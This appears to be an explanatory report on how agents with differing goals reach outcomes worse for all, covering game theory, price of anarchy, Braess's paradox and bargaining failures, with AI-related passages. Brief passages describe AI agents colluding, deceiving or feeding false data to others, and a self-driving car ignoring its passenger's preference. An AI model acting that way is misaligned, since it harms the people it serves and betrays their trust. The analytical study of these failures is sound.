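# Goal mismatch between agents and outcomes that serve none of them

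## How agents with different goals can all end up worse off

Goal mismatch arises when agents in the same environment have different goals and so rank the possible outcomes differently. An agent is a person, program or AI model that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, often on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. Mismatch is common and often harmless. A buyer and a seller, for example, want different prices but still trade. But sometimes agents that each choose well by their own goal reach an outcome that all of them consider worse than another they could have reached.

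Since around 1950, game theorists have studied how agents with different goals can all end up worse off. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Computer scientists encountered the same problem when they began to build systems out of many programs that share processors and communication channels.

Treating the problem mathematically requires expressing each agent's goal in numbers. A loss function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent tries to make that number small. Economists more often use a payoff, which is the loss with its sign reversed, so the agent tries to make it large.

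### Two controllers in one room

Take a room that rests at 20 degrees when nothing heats or cools it. Two controllers act on it. The first has a target of 22 degrees and the second a target of 18. Each chooses an effort, u1 or u2, measured in degrees, where a positive number means heating and a negative number means cooling. The temperature is then

T = 20 + u1 + u2.

Effort uses energy, so each controller's loss has two parts, the squared distance from its own target and the squared effort multiplied by a cost c:

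L1 = (T − 22)² + c·u1²

L2 = (T − 18)² + c·u2²

With both controllers off, the room stays at 20 and each loses 2² = 4.

Now let each controller adjust. A best response is the choice that makes an agent's own loss as small as possible, given what the others are doing. Setting the derivative of L1 with respect to u1 to zero gives the first controller's best response, and the same step for L2 gives the second's:

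u1 = (2 − u2)/(1 + c)

u2 = −(2 + u1)/(1 + c)

Suppose the penalty on effort is small, with c = 0.1. If the second controller is off, the first does best by heating 1.8 degrees, which cuts its loss from 4 to 0.36. The room is then at 21.8 degrees, which gives the second controller a loss of 14.6, and its best response is to cool by 3.5 degrees. The first then does best by heating 5.0 degrees, the second by cooling 6.3, and both keep increasing their effort in response to each other.

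The escalation has a limit. Adding the two best-response equations gives (1 + c)(u1 + u2) = −(u1 + u2), which can hold only if the efforts sum to zero. Substituting u2 = −u1 into the first equation leaves c·u1 = 2, so

u1 = 2/c and u2 = −2/c.

With c = 0.1, one controller heats by 20 degrees while the other cools by 20. The room stays at 20 degrees, as it would with both off, but each controller's loss is 4 + 4/c = 44 instead of 4.

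This resting point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one such equilibrium, provided the players may choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities. The theorem does not directly cover the room, which has a continuous range of efforts, but the derivation above finds the equilibrium and shows that there is only one. The theorem also does not guarantee that an equilibrium is good for the players. The paper's second example is a game whose only equilibrium gives both players −1, although another pair of moves would give them both 1.

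Neither controller stops, because stopping alone would increase its loss. If the first switched off while the second kept cooling by 20, the room would fall to 0 degrees and the first controller's loss would rise from 44 to 22² = 484. Even heating by 19 instead of 20 would raise its loss to 45.1. If somebody switched both controllers off at once, either could still cut its own loss to 0.36 by switching back on, which is how the escalation started.

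An outcome like this one is jointly bad, meaning that the agents could have reached another outcome that all of them prefer. Economists say that the better outcome strictly Pareto-dominates the worse one. The cause here is an externality, which is an effect of one agent's action on another agent's loss that the first agent does not take into account. L1 has no term for the effect of heating on the second controller.

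Welfare, a related but separate idea, is the sum of all the agents' payoffs, or minus the sum of their losses. The total loss is 88 at the equilibrium and 8 with both controllers off, which is the lowest possible total. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total loss at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total, and in this room it is 11. Adding up losses assumes that the agents' units are comparable, but judging an outcome jointly bad only requires comparing each agent's result with its own results in other outcomes.

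For any targets 20 + d and 20 − d, the same arithmetic gives equilibrium efforts of d/c and −d/c, and each controller wastes d²/c. Doubling the distance between the targets therefore quadruples the waste. Waste also increases as effort becomes easier (lower c). With targets of 22 and 18, each controller wastes 4 when c = 1, 40 when c = 0.1 and 400 when c = 0.01. A more efficient heater and cooler would leave both sides worse off, because each would push harder against the other.

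*Sparse One-Step-Ahead Optimal Control of Time-Varying Affine Opinion Networks* (2026) models players who try to steer the opinions in a network towards different targets. Each player's cost is squared error plus squared effort, a standard form of loss function. The paper compares the Nash action with the action that minimises the summed cost, and reports the difference between the two totals instead of their ratio, because the ratio is undefined when the best possible total is zero.

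People behaved in a similar way in at least one physical experiment. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had two players each hold the handle of a robotic arm. The sum of their hand displacements set the position of a virtual mass, and simulated springs made longer movements harder. One player had to bring the mass to the right position along one axis, the other along the perpendicular axis, and neither could see the other's hand or screen. The mass reaches the target if each player moves only along their own axis, but it also does if both move along the diagonal, and then each hand travels about 30 percent less. On average, four pairs of players drifted towards the less efficient solution of moving along their own axes, while four people who each worked both handles settled near the diagonal.

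Individual games varied a good deal, and the waste differs slightly from that in the room because the players fail to help each other, while the controllers work against each other. But the explanation is the same. Until one person had both tasks, a player had nothing to gain and something to lose from a movement that helped only the other player.

### Three routes to a jointly bad outcome

The room is an example of an inefficient equilibrium. Agents can also all end up worse off through a coordination failure, or because they never strike a deal that would have suited them all. These causes can overlap, but it helps to distinguish them because they need different remedies.

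**Inefficient equilibrium.** The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tested on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), police hold two robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same terms. A prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. With higher numbers for better results, and A's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

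| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A confesses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by confessing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The same holds for B. So both confess and get 2, though both could have had 3. This argument doesn't require either prisoner to be selfish or to know anything about the other's preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the payoffs can stand for any goals, so two charities with different causes could face the same problem as two thieves.

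Braun and his co-authors also used their robotic arms to set up this game, with stiffer springs in place of longer prison sentences. All eight pairs of players tended strongly towards the equivalent of both confessing, while eight people who each played both roles, one with each hand, strongly preferred the equivalent of both staying silent.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if everyone does so. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. The best-known example for larger groups is the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968 with a story about herders who share a pasture. Each extra animal brings income to its owner, but all the herders share the damage to the grass.

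Suppose there are ten herders, each earning 10 from a single cow. A second cow earns its owner another 5 and costs every herder, the owner included, 1 in lost grazing. One herder's payoffs are then:

| | Nine others keep one cow each | Nine others keep two cows each |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep one cow** | 10 | 1 |
| **Keep two cows** | 14 | 5 |

The second cow is always worth 4 to its owner, but it takes a total of 9 from the other herders, which is the externality. When all ten herders follow their own interest and add a second cow, each ends up with 5 instead of 10. On a real pasture, a few animals may do no noticeable damage, and an empty field benefits nobody, so the highest total can come from a level of grazing between none and unrestricted.

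**Coordination failure.** Even agents that want the same thing can do badly if they don't coordinate their actions. Suppose both controllers in the room have a target of 22, with c = 0.1 as before. If each acts as though it were alone, each heats by 1.8 degrees, the room overshoots to 23.6, and each loses 3.0. If they had shared the heating, each would have lost about 0.1.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that produced this type of failure in language models. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both models had the goal of clearing the road, and either rule would have worked if both had followed it. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes,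 compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

The standard game for this route is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a share of the stag a value of 4, a hare 3, and a lone attempt at a stag nothing:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
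|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are two equilibria, one where both hunters go for the stag and one where both go for hare, because each does best by matching the other. Both prefer the stag, but it is the riskier choice. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. The stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other will turn up is more than three in four. Cooperation is much harder in larger groups. If a hunt needed all ten members of a party, each would have to be about 97 percent sure that any given one of the other nine would turn up.

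The hunters in the stag hunt have slightly different goals, since each would rather the other be the one left hunting the stag alone. But both do best if they hunt it together, so a credible promise from one to the other can be enough to make them cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk alone changes nothing, because a prisoner who believes the other's promise to stay silent still gains by confessing.

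Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. The players choose between confessing every time and a conditional plan, which is to stay silent until the other confesses and then confess in every later round. Two players who follow the conditional plan get 7.5 each, while a player who always confesses against it gets 7. Against someone who always confesses, a player gets 4 by following the conditional plan and 5 by always confessing. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, but each player still has to trust the other to cooperate.

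In many situations, agents could escape a bad outcome by making a deal, but they don't make one. One obstacle is that promises may not be binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would be happier after a swap, but each would be happier still to get the other's cap and keep their own. Without some way to enforce the exchange, both keep what they have. Markets must overcome or avoid this problem before any trade can take place.

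The other obstacle is disagreement about terms. Both controllers would gain from almost any deal, but some deals favour one controller over the other. If the second controller stays off and the first heats by 2 degrees, the first loses 0.4 and the second loses 16. If the first stays off and the second cools by 2 degrees, those losses are reversed. Either deal is better for both than the 44 each loses without one, but those losses continue if one holds out for 22 degrees and the other for 18. Hammond and colleagues list both obstacles among the causes of conflict, describing them as the inability to make credible commitments and inconsistent demands over how to divide a resource.

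Two situations look similar but fall outside the definition. When one agent wins at another's expense, the result may be unfair or harmful, but it is not jointly bad. For example, a prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent gets 4, the best possible result, so there is no alternative that both would prefer. The second situation is collusion, where firms quietly keep their prices high together. The firms do well by their own goals, while their customers pay more. If the customers count as agents too, collusion is another case of some agents winning and others losing.

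### How AI research has named the problem

Designers of systems built out of many programs, or agents, often assume without saying so that if one agent gets better at its own task and the others perform as before, the whole system gets better. *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) calls this the local improvement assumption. It defines a social pathology as system behaviour in which the agents interact in a way that makes the assumption false.

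One classification divides these outcomes into four types. In the tragedy of the commons, agents degrade a shared resource. In lock-in, each agent gains by conforming to what the others do, but the group loses diversity or settles on an inferior standard. In cycling, agents keep reacting to each other without lasting gain, as in an arms race that leaves both countries poorer and no more secure. In blocking, an agent occupies a role when the system would be better off with another agent in it.

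Jensen and Lesser's example of a commons is a processor with 100 units of capacity that spends 2 units per program on switching between programs. Ten programs leave 80 units for useful work, or 8 each. When an eleventh joins, useful work falls to 78 units. This is a loss of welfare but not a jointly bad outcome, because the newcomer goes from nothing to about 7 units. "Social pathology" is the broader term because it applies to the system as a whole, whether or not every agent loses. Jensen and Lesser also note that a designer could guarantee the local improvement assumption by making the agents fully independent, but this would lose the benefits of their interaction.

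In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) instead defines multi-agent failure in terms of the individual agent. It occurs when other agents' actions lead an agent that could have done well to behave in a way that harms its own results. Manheim distinguishes five forms: accidental steering, where several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee; coordination failure; adversarial optimisation, where an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's understanding of the world; feeding a victim false or filtered data; and taking over a victim's goal directly. The last three have a winner as well as a loser, so most cases fall outside the definition of a jointly bad outcome.

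The model of coordination failure more closely resembles the room example. Agents divide limited funds between bidding for a share of a fixed resource and putting that share to use. Bids only change who holds the resource, so money spent on outbidding others cannot be used productively. This can happen even when all the agents have the same goal. Manheim attributes all five forms to agents having overly simple models of one another. That cannot fully explain jointly bad outcomes, because the two controllers in the room would each lose 44 even if they knew each other's loss functions perfectly.

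Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable. When cooperation is desirable and the agents have the same goal, failure to cooperate is miscoordination. Members of a relay team can have the same goal in this sense, but two runners who each want the gold medal have opposed goals because only one of them can win it. When cooperation is desirable and the goals partly differ, the failure is conflict, defined as any outcome that could be improved for some agent without making another worse off. The definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. It also covers an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which three copies of a model had incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. When cooperation is undesirable, as between competing sellers, the failure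 is collusion.

Of the three, conflict is closest to this report's subject, and better technology may not remove it. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But in both conflict and collusion, the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing those goals. Making every agent perfectly faithful to its principal doesn't help either if the principals want different things.

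## Theory: why separate optimisation leaves gains unused, and how much is lost

### A small joint step that helps both agents

An agent that minimises its own loss keeps adjusting what it controls until no small change lowers that loss. A short calculation shows why agents that all do this usually stop at an outcome they could all improve by changing together.

Let agent 1 choose a number x1 and agent 2 a number x2. Their losses L1 and L2 depend on both numbers and are smooth, so they have a slope everywhere. Suppose the agents are at a Nash equilibrium and neither number is at the end of its permitted range. Then

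∂L1/∂x1 = 0 and ∂L2/∂x2 = 0,

because an agent facing a slope in its own variable could lower its loss by moving downhill. Nothing forces the cross slopes to be zero as well:

a = ∂L1/∂x2 and b = ∂L2/∂x1.

These slopes measure the externalities. Now let both agents move a little at the same time, agent 1 by d1 and agent 2 by d2. Each agent's own move has almost no effect on its own loss, so the losses change by about

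ΔL1 ≈ a·d2 and ΔL2 ≈ b·d1.

If neither a nor b is zero, both agents can do better than the equilibrium. Agent 2 can move in whichever direction lowers L1, and agent 1 in whichever direction lowers L2. Both losses fall if the steps are small enough, because the terms the approximation ignores shrink with the square of the step and become too small to cancel the gain.

In the room with two controllers, one heating by 20 degrees and the other cooling by 20, the cross slopes are −4 and 4. If each controller cuts its effort by 1 degree, the formula predicts that each loss will fall by 4, from 44 to 40. The exact loss is 40.1 for each.

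*Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, 1983) proves a general version for any number of players, each controlling any number of variables. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make some player better off and none worse off. Dubey showed that, in almost every game with smooth payoffs, an equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player is at a vertex, a corner of that player's range of choices. Exceptions exist, but a tiny change to the payoffs can remove them.

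The proof works by counting equations. An equilibrium away from the edges must satisfy one equation per variable, which typically leaves only isolated points. Efficiency adds another equation (a·b = 0 for two agents with one variable each), which an isolated point will satisfy only by coincidence.

In Dubey's example, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The numbers are the coordinates of a point, and each player wants that point to be close to their own target. Suppose the targets are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7). Player 1 controls the first coordinate and picks 0.2, while player 2 controls the second and picks 0.7. With squared distance as the loss, each player loses 0.16. At the point halfway between the targets, each would lose 0.08.

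### When the argument does not apply

If the targets in the example move outside the square, to (−1, 0.3) and (−0.5, 0.7), player 1 picks 0, the lowest number allowed, and player 2 picks 0.7. Player 1 would still like player 2 to choose a lower number, but could only offer a first number below 0 in return, which the rules don't allow. This equilibrium, on the edge of the square, is efficient and stays efficient if the targets shift slightly.

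In a game with a short list of moves, a player is at a vertex when they choose one move with certainty. An equilibrium of this kind can be efficient, as when two hunters both go for the stag, or inefficient, as when two prisoners both confess. But the theorem does apply when everyone chooses at random. The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with a probability of three in four. Each then expects a payoff of 3, although both would get 4 if they always went for the stag.

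The argument also fails when the cross slopes are zero, which happens at both extremes of goal mismatch. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so no outcome is better for both. At an equilibrium, agent 2's loss has zero slope in its own variable, so agent 1's loss does too. If the agents have identical goals, L1 and L2 are the same function, so the cross slopes are again zero at an equilibrium. No small step helps them, although a much better equilibrium may exist further away, as in a coordination failure.

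Ray and Vohra (2018) found a less obvious exception in *Games of Love and Hate*. They consider players who care about their own actions and about how well the others are doing, but not about what the others do. For instance, a parent might want a child to be happy but not mind how the child spends the day. When the child has made the best choice for itself, a small change in that choice barely affects the child's happiness, so it barely affects the parent's. Ray and Vohra proved that every equilibrium of such a game is efficient, whether the players wish each other well or ill, provided that each set of actions leads to only one set of payoffs.

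### Measuring the loss

Dubey's theorem shows that unused gains are normal, but they could be tiny. Computer scientists measure them with the price of anarchy, a ratio that comes from *Worst-case Equilibria* by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), the journal version of a 1999 paper. Computer scientists could already measure what an algorithm loses by having too little computing power or by not knowing the future. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted a similar measure of what a network such as the internet loses because nobody coordinates its users.

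Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's simplest case has two users and two identical links. Each user sends one unit of traffic, and the delay on a link equals the traffic on it. If each user picks a link at random, neither can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium. They pick the same link half the time, so the busiest link carries 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 if they used separate links. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measure the group's outcome by the load on the busiest link, so the price of anarchy is 3/2. They proved that it is never higher with two identical links, however many users there are. With links of different speeds it can reach at least 1.618, and it grows slowly without limit as the number of links increases.

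Using separate links is also an equilibrium, and a better one for both users. The ratio is 3/2 only because it is defined using the worst equilibrium. This loss is a coordination failure, since both users want to avoid each other. Road traffic gives clearer examples of loss caused by differing goals.

### Two roads and a shortcut

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Many drivers have to get from one town to another by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60x minutes when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes 30 minutes with half the traffic and 60 with all of it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it, and the trip takes everyone 60 minutes.

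If a share x took the narrow road, the average time would be

60(1 − x) + 60x².

The average journey time is lowest when half the drivers take each road. Half then need 60 minutes and half need 30, for an average of 45. When drivers choose for themselves, the average is 60 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. The loss arises because each driver who moves to the narrow road slows down everyone already on it but considers only their own journey time.

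Strictly speaking, the equilibrium is not jointly bad, because drivers on the wide road still take 60 minutes under the better arrangement and so gain nothing from it. If the same people drove every day and took turns on the narrow road, all of them would gain.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. Pigou's example reaches this bound. The result holds for networks of any size and shape, with any number of starting points and destinations, but it assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

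The mathematician Dietrich Braess described a stranger effect in 1968, in a paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. A common version has 4,000 drivers going from Start to End, through either A or B. With T drivers on a road, the times in minutes are:

| Road | Time |
|---|---|
| Start to A | T/100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
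| B to End | T/100 |

The drivers split evenly, 2,000 on each route, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a link opens from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try the route Start–A–B–End needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow until all 4,000 take it, and each journey takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a teaching page from Heidelberg University, shows that a single driver who returned to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, compared with 80 on the shortcut. This equilibrium is jointly bad in the full sense, since every driver loses 15 minutes compared with everyone ignoring the link. A planner who could direct each car would send just 500 drivers across the link, which would lower the average time only from 65 to 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is about 1.24, within the limit of 4/3.

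The same thing can happen without anyone making choices. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device in which a weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise. Springs stretch in proportion to force, much as these roads slow in proportion to traffic, so the 4/3 bound also applies to the device. Cutting strings therefore can't bring the weight closer to the support than three quarters of its original distance.

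Whether a network can produce jointly bad outcomes depends partly on its shape. Milchtaich shows in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (2006) that Braess's paradox can occur in a network with one starting point and one destination unless the network can be built by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Pigou's two roads can be built this way, but Braess's network cannot, because of its link from A to B.

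### When the ratio has no upper limit

The 4/3 bound holds when delays rise linearly with traffic. Suppose Pigou's narrow road instead takes 60·x^d minutes. With a large d, the road has almost no delay until nearly everyone is on it, and then the delay rises sharply. Selfish drivers still all take it, and each needs 60 minutes. But if d = 100, moving 4.5 percent of them to the wide road would cut the average to 3.3 minutes. The price of anarchy is 3.5 for d = 10 and 18 for d = 100, and it keeps growing with d.

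The room has no upper limit either, since its price of anarchy is 1 + 1/c, where c is the cost of effort.

Roughgarden and Tardos did find a guarantee that holds whenever delays never fall as traffic rises, however steeply they increase. When drivers choose their own routes, their total travel time is never more than the lowest total possible with twice as much traffic on the same roads. Halving the traffic and letting drivers choose their routes therefore reduces total travel time at least as much as directing all the original traffic perfectly.

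### Bounds that cover agents that are still learning

All these ratios assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, which they may not. Some games have several equilibria, some have none without random choices, and in others finding one takes an impractical amount of computation. Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) showed that many known bounds hold anyway, because their proofs rely very little on the equilibrium assumption.

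Write C(s) for the total cost of an outcome s, and s* for the best outcome. Let Ci(si*, s−i) be the cost to player i of switching alone to its part in the best outcome, while everyone else stays as they are in s. A game is smooth, in a sense unrelated to smooth curves, if there are numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for every outcome s

Σ Ci(si*, s−i) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The left side adds up the cost each player would face if it alone switched to its part of the ideal plan. The condition limits how much the other players' current behaviour can raise this total.

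At an equilibrium no lone switch helps, so each player's cost is at most what it would be after switching. Adding this up over the players gives

C(s) ≤ Σ Ci(si*, s−i) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s),

and rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

So the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). In a game where a finite number of players choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, whose costs rise linearly with the number of users, the condition holds with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is 5/2. This is higher than 4/3 because each player now makes up a noticeable part of the traffic.

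The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to show that no agent would lower its cost by switching to its part in the best outcome. A learning agent can meet this condition on average. An agent has no regret if, over a long period, its average cost is no higher than if it had always made the best single choice, given what the others did. Several simple learning algorithms guarantee that regret shrinks towards zero. If every agent uses one, averaging the inequality over time gives the same bound, even if the agents' choices never stabilise.

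Players without regret can still do worse than at a good equilibrium. Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six resources, where the cost of a resource is the number of players using it. If each player takes a different resource, each has a cost of 1. But the players can also cycle for ever through outcomes in which some of them share a resource. Their average cost is then 1.5, and none of them has regret.

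Similar bounds hold when players' choices are slightly imperfect. If each player's cost is at most 10 percent above what it would be after any switch, the bound of 5/2 rises to about 2.9. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) extends the bounds to players who don't know each other's preferences, as long as those preferences are statistically independent. There is no general extension when preferences are correlated.

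Losses are similarly limited in some markets. When firms compete by choosing where to build facilities, equilibria in a broad class of models achieve at least half the highest possible welfare. The same is true when bidders compete in several auctions at once and each winner pays the second-highest bid, provided that extra goods are worth less the more a bidder already has and nobody bids more than the goods are worth to them. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) discusses games whose equilibria approach full efficiency as the number of players grows, roughly because each player's influence on the outcome becomes negligible. But having many players doesn't guarantee efficiency, since Pigou's drivers each have a negligible influence and still spend a third more time than necessary.

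The smoothness argument gives no bound when switching alone to the ideal plan can be disastrous. For example, in a network where each member pays for its own links and relies on links that others pay for, a member that switches alone to its part in the ideal plan may be cut off. The argument also fails for the room with c = 0.1, because a controller that switches off alone leaves the other's effort unopposed. Other methods can still give a price of anarchy for the equilibria of such games, as the direct calculation does for the room, but those bounds may not hold for agents that are still learning.

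### The deal that agents never strike

So far the agents have only chosen their own actions. If they can also talk and make agreements, it is harder to explain why they would accept a jointly bad outcome. War is the classic case, and *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard analysis. Fighting is costly and risky, so under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

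Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. State A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. A can therefore expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and B can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Both would do better with any settlement that gives A between 70 and 90 and B the rest. This range is 20 wide, equal to their combined losses from fighting. Larger losses would widen the range, while different odds would only move it. The arithmetic assumes that neither side enjoys risk and that they can divide the territory as they like.

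The same reasoning applies to lawsuits and strikes, so the question is why the parties don't always settle. Fearon found two main explanations.

States have private information about their own strength and determination, and reasons to lie about it. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. A strong A would accept 70 or more and a weak one 30 or more. B can make one offer. Offering 70 guarantees peace and leaves B with 30. Offering 30 leaves B with 70 if A is weak, but leads to war and an expected 10 if A is strong. B's average is therefore 40, so B does better by offering 30 and accepting an even chance of war. A strong A would like to reveal its strength, but announcing it won't work, because a weak A would say the same.

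**Inability to commit.** Suppose the two sides are equally strong today, but A will have an 80 percent chance of winning next year. If B fights now, it expects 50 − 10 = 40. If it waits, A can use its new strength to demand at least 70, leaving B with 30 at most. A would promise B 45 to avoid a war now, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. B therefore attacks, even though both sides know everything relevant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this to a state about to develop artificial superintelligence, whose rivals might prefer to attack while they still can.

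Fearon gave less weight to a third explanation, that the stakes may be indivisible. Two claimants cannot split a throne 80-20. They could draw lots, with A getting an 80 percent chance, which is worth more to both than fighting. But whoever loses the draw gets nothing and could then do better by fighting, so Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Powell also thinks that private information explains long wars poorly, which is plausible because years of fighting should teach both sides a good deal about who is stronger.

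The explanations suggest different remedies for agents in general. Better ways to verify claims would help when agents have private information, but would not help B in the second example, where no one has private information.

### Agents that expect different equilibria

Agents that would all accept a fair outcome can still fail to reach one if they aim for different fair outcomes. Suppose two companies each build an AI agent, and the agents share a machine that only one can use per day. If both claim it, neither gets it. In one fair and efficient equilibrium, agent 1 claims the machine on odd days and agent 2 on even days. In another, the days are reversed. If the first company trains its agent for the first equilibrium and the second company trains its agent for the second, both agents claim the machine on odd days and neither claims it on even days, so neither ever gets to use it.

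*Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (Nguyen, White and Nguyen, 2023) points out that choices taken from different equilibria need not form an equilibrium. Repeated interaction makes this problem worse because it creates more possible equilibria. According to a group of results called folk theorems, almost any division can be an equilibrium if agents care enough about the future and each gets more than it could secure alone. The agents keep to the division because they expect punishment if they don't. Two agents with different ideas of fairness may each treat the other's normal behaviour as a violation and punish it.

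Agents that settle on the same equilibrium can still be stuck in a poor one, like two hunters who both go for hare. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two users of a wireless network have each taken the wrong one of two channels, and either would get an even lower speed by switching alone.

Different priors, meaning the probabilities agents assign before seeing any evidence, cause a related problem. Suppose one agent threatens another with damage of 100 unless it hands over 20. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has bound itself to act, and should give in if it thinks the chance of that is above 20 percent. A threatener that expects the target to start from 50 percent will bind itself, because it expects the target to give in. If the target instead starts from 10 percent, it refuses, and the threatener carries out a threat that both wanted to avoid.

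If both had known that they shared a prior of 50 percent, the target would have paid. If the shared prior had been 10 percent, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and not committed itself. Neither case would have led to damage. Economic models usually assume a common prior, but agents designed and trained by different organisations have no particular reason to share one.

### From worst cases to an actual system

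The operator of a system can use a price of anarchy bound to limit how much central control could gain, without studying any particular user. If delays in a network rise linearly with traffic and each user adds only a tiny share of it, perfect central control would cut total delay by at most a quarter. In smooth games, the operator doesn't need to know how the agents choose either, because the bound holds whenever their regret is low.

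But the operator has to know how delays grow with load. In Pigou's example, the difference between a ratio of 4/3 and 18 comes entirely from how travel time on the narrow road rises when the road is nearly full, which may be hard to observe before it happens. The operator also has to check that the agents have low regret, whether they are people or AI models that nobody built to minimise it.

The price of anarchy also depends on where zero is set on each agent's loss scale. If 100 were added to both controllers' losses in the room, they would make the same decisions and each would still lose 40 more than necessary, but the ratio would drop from 11 to about 1.4. Travel time has a natural zero, so ratios make sense for roads. For agents whose goals have no natural zero, the size of each agent's avoidable loss, measured in its own units, is more informative.

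A missing bound also does not mean that a system performs badly. The unlimited ratios come from games constructed to be extreme, and real roads rarely go from empty to jammed because of the last few percent of drivers. An outcome can also be worse for everyone even when the ratio is small, as in Braess's example with 4,000 drivers, where it is only 1.24. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou cite numerical experiments on networks in which equilibria were more than 20 percent worse than the best outcome. Finding the corresponding figure for another system requires simulating or measuring it.

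## Theory: does a smaller difference in goals mean a smaller loss?

In the room with two controllers, halving the distance between the targets cuts each controller's waste to a quarter. In many other games, bringing agents' goals closer together doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. Agents with almost the same goals can lose nearly everything they could have gained, and agents that care about one another sometimes do worse than selfish ones.

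### Agents that act for principals

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations in which several principals each act through an agent of their own. In their example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and choose between a motorway and a coast road. Sharing a road slows both cars down, and the cars' goals differ somewhat from their passengers':

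| Choice of roads | Payoffs of cars 1 and 2 | Payoffs of passengers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Car 1 motorway, car 2 coast | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Car 1 coast, car 2 motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the coast road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car gets more from the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 5 in total. They would have got 10 if the first car had taken the coast road. This is partly a failure of control, because the first car did not follow its passenger's preference for the coast, and partly a failure of cooperation, because the cars crowded onto one road. Either failure can come from differing goals or from a lack of skill, so Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each from 0 to 1.

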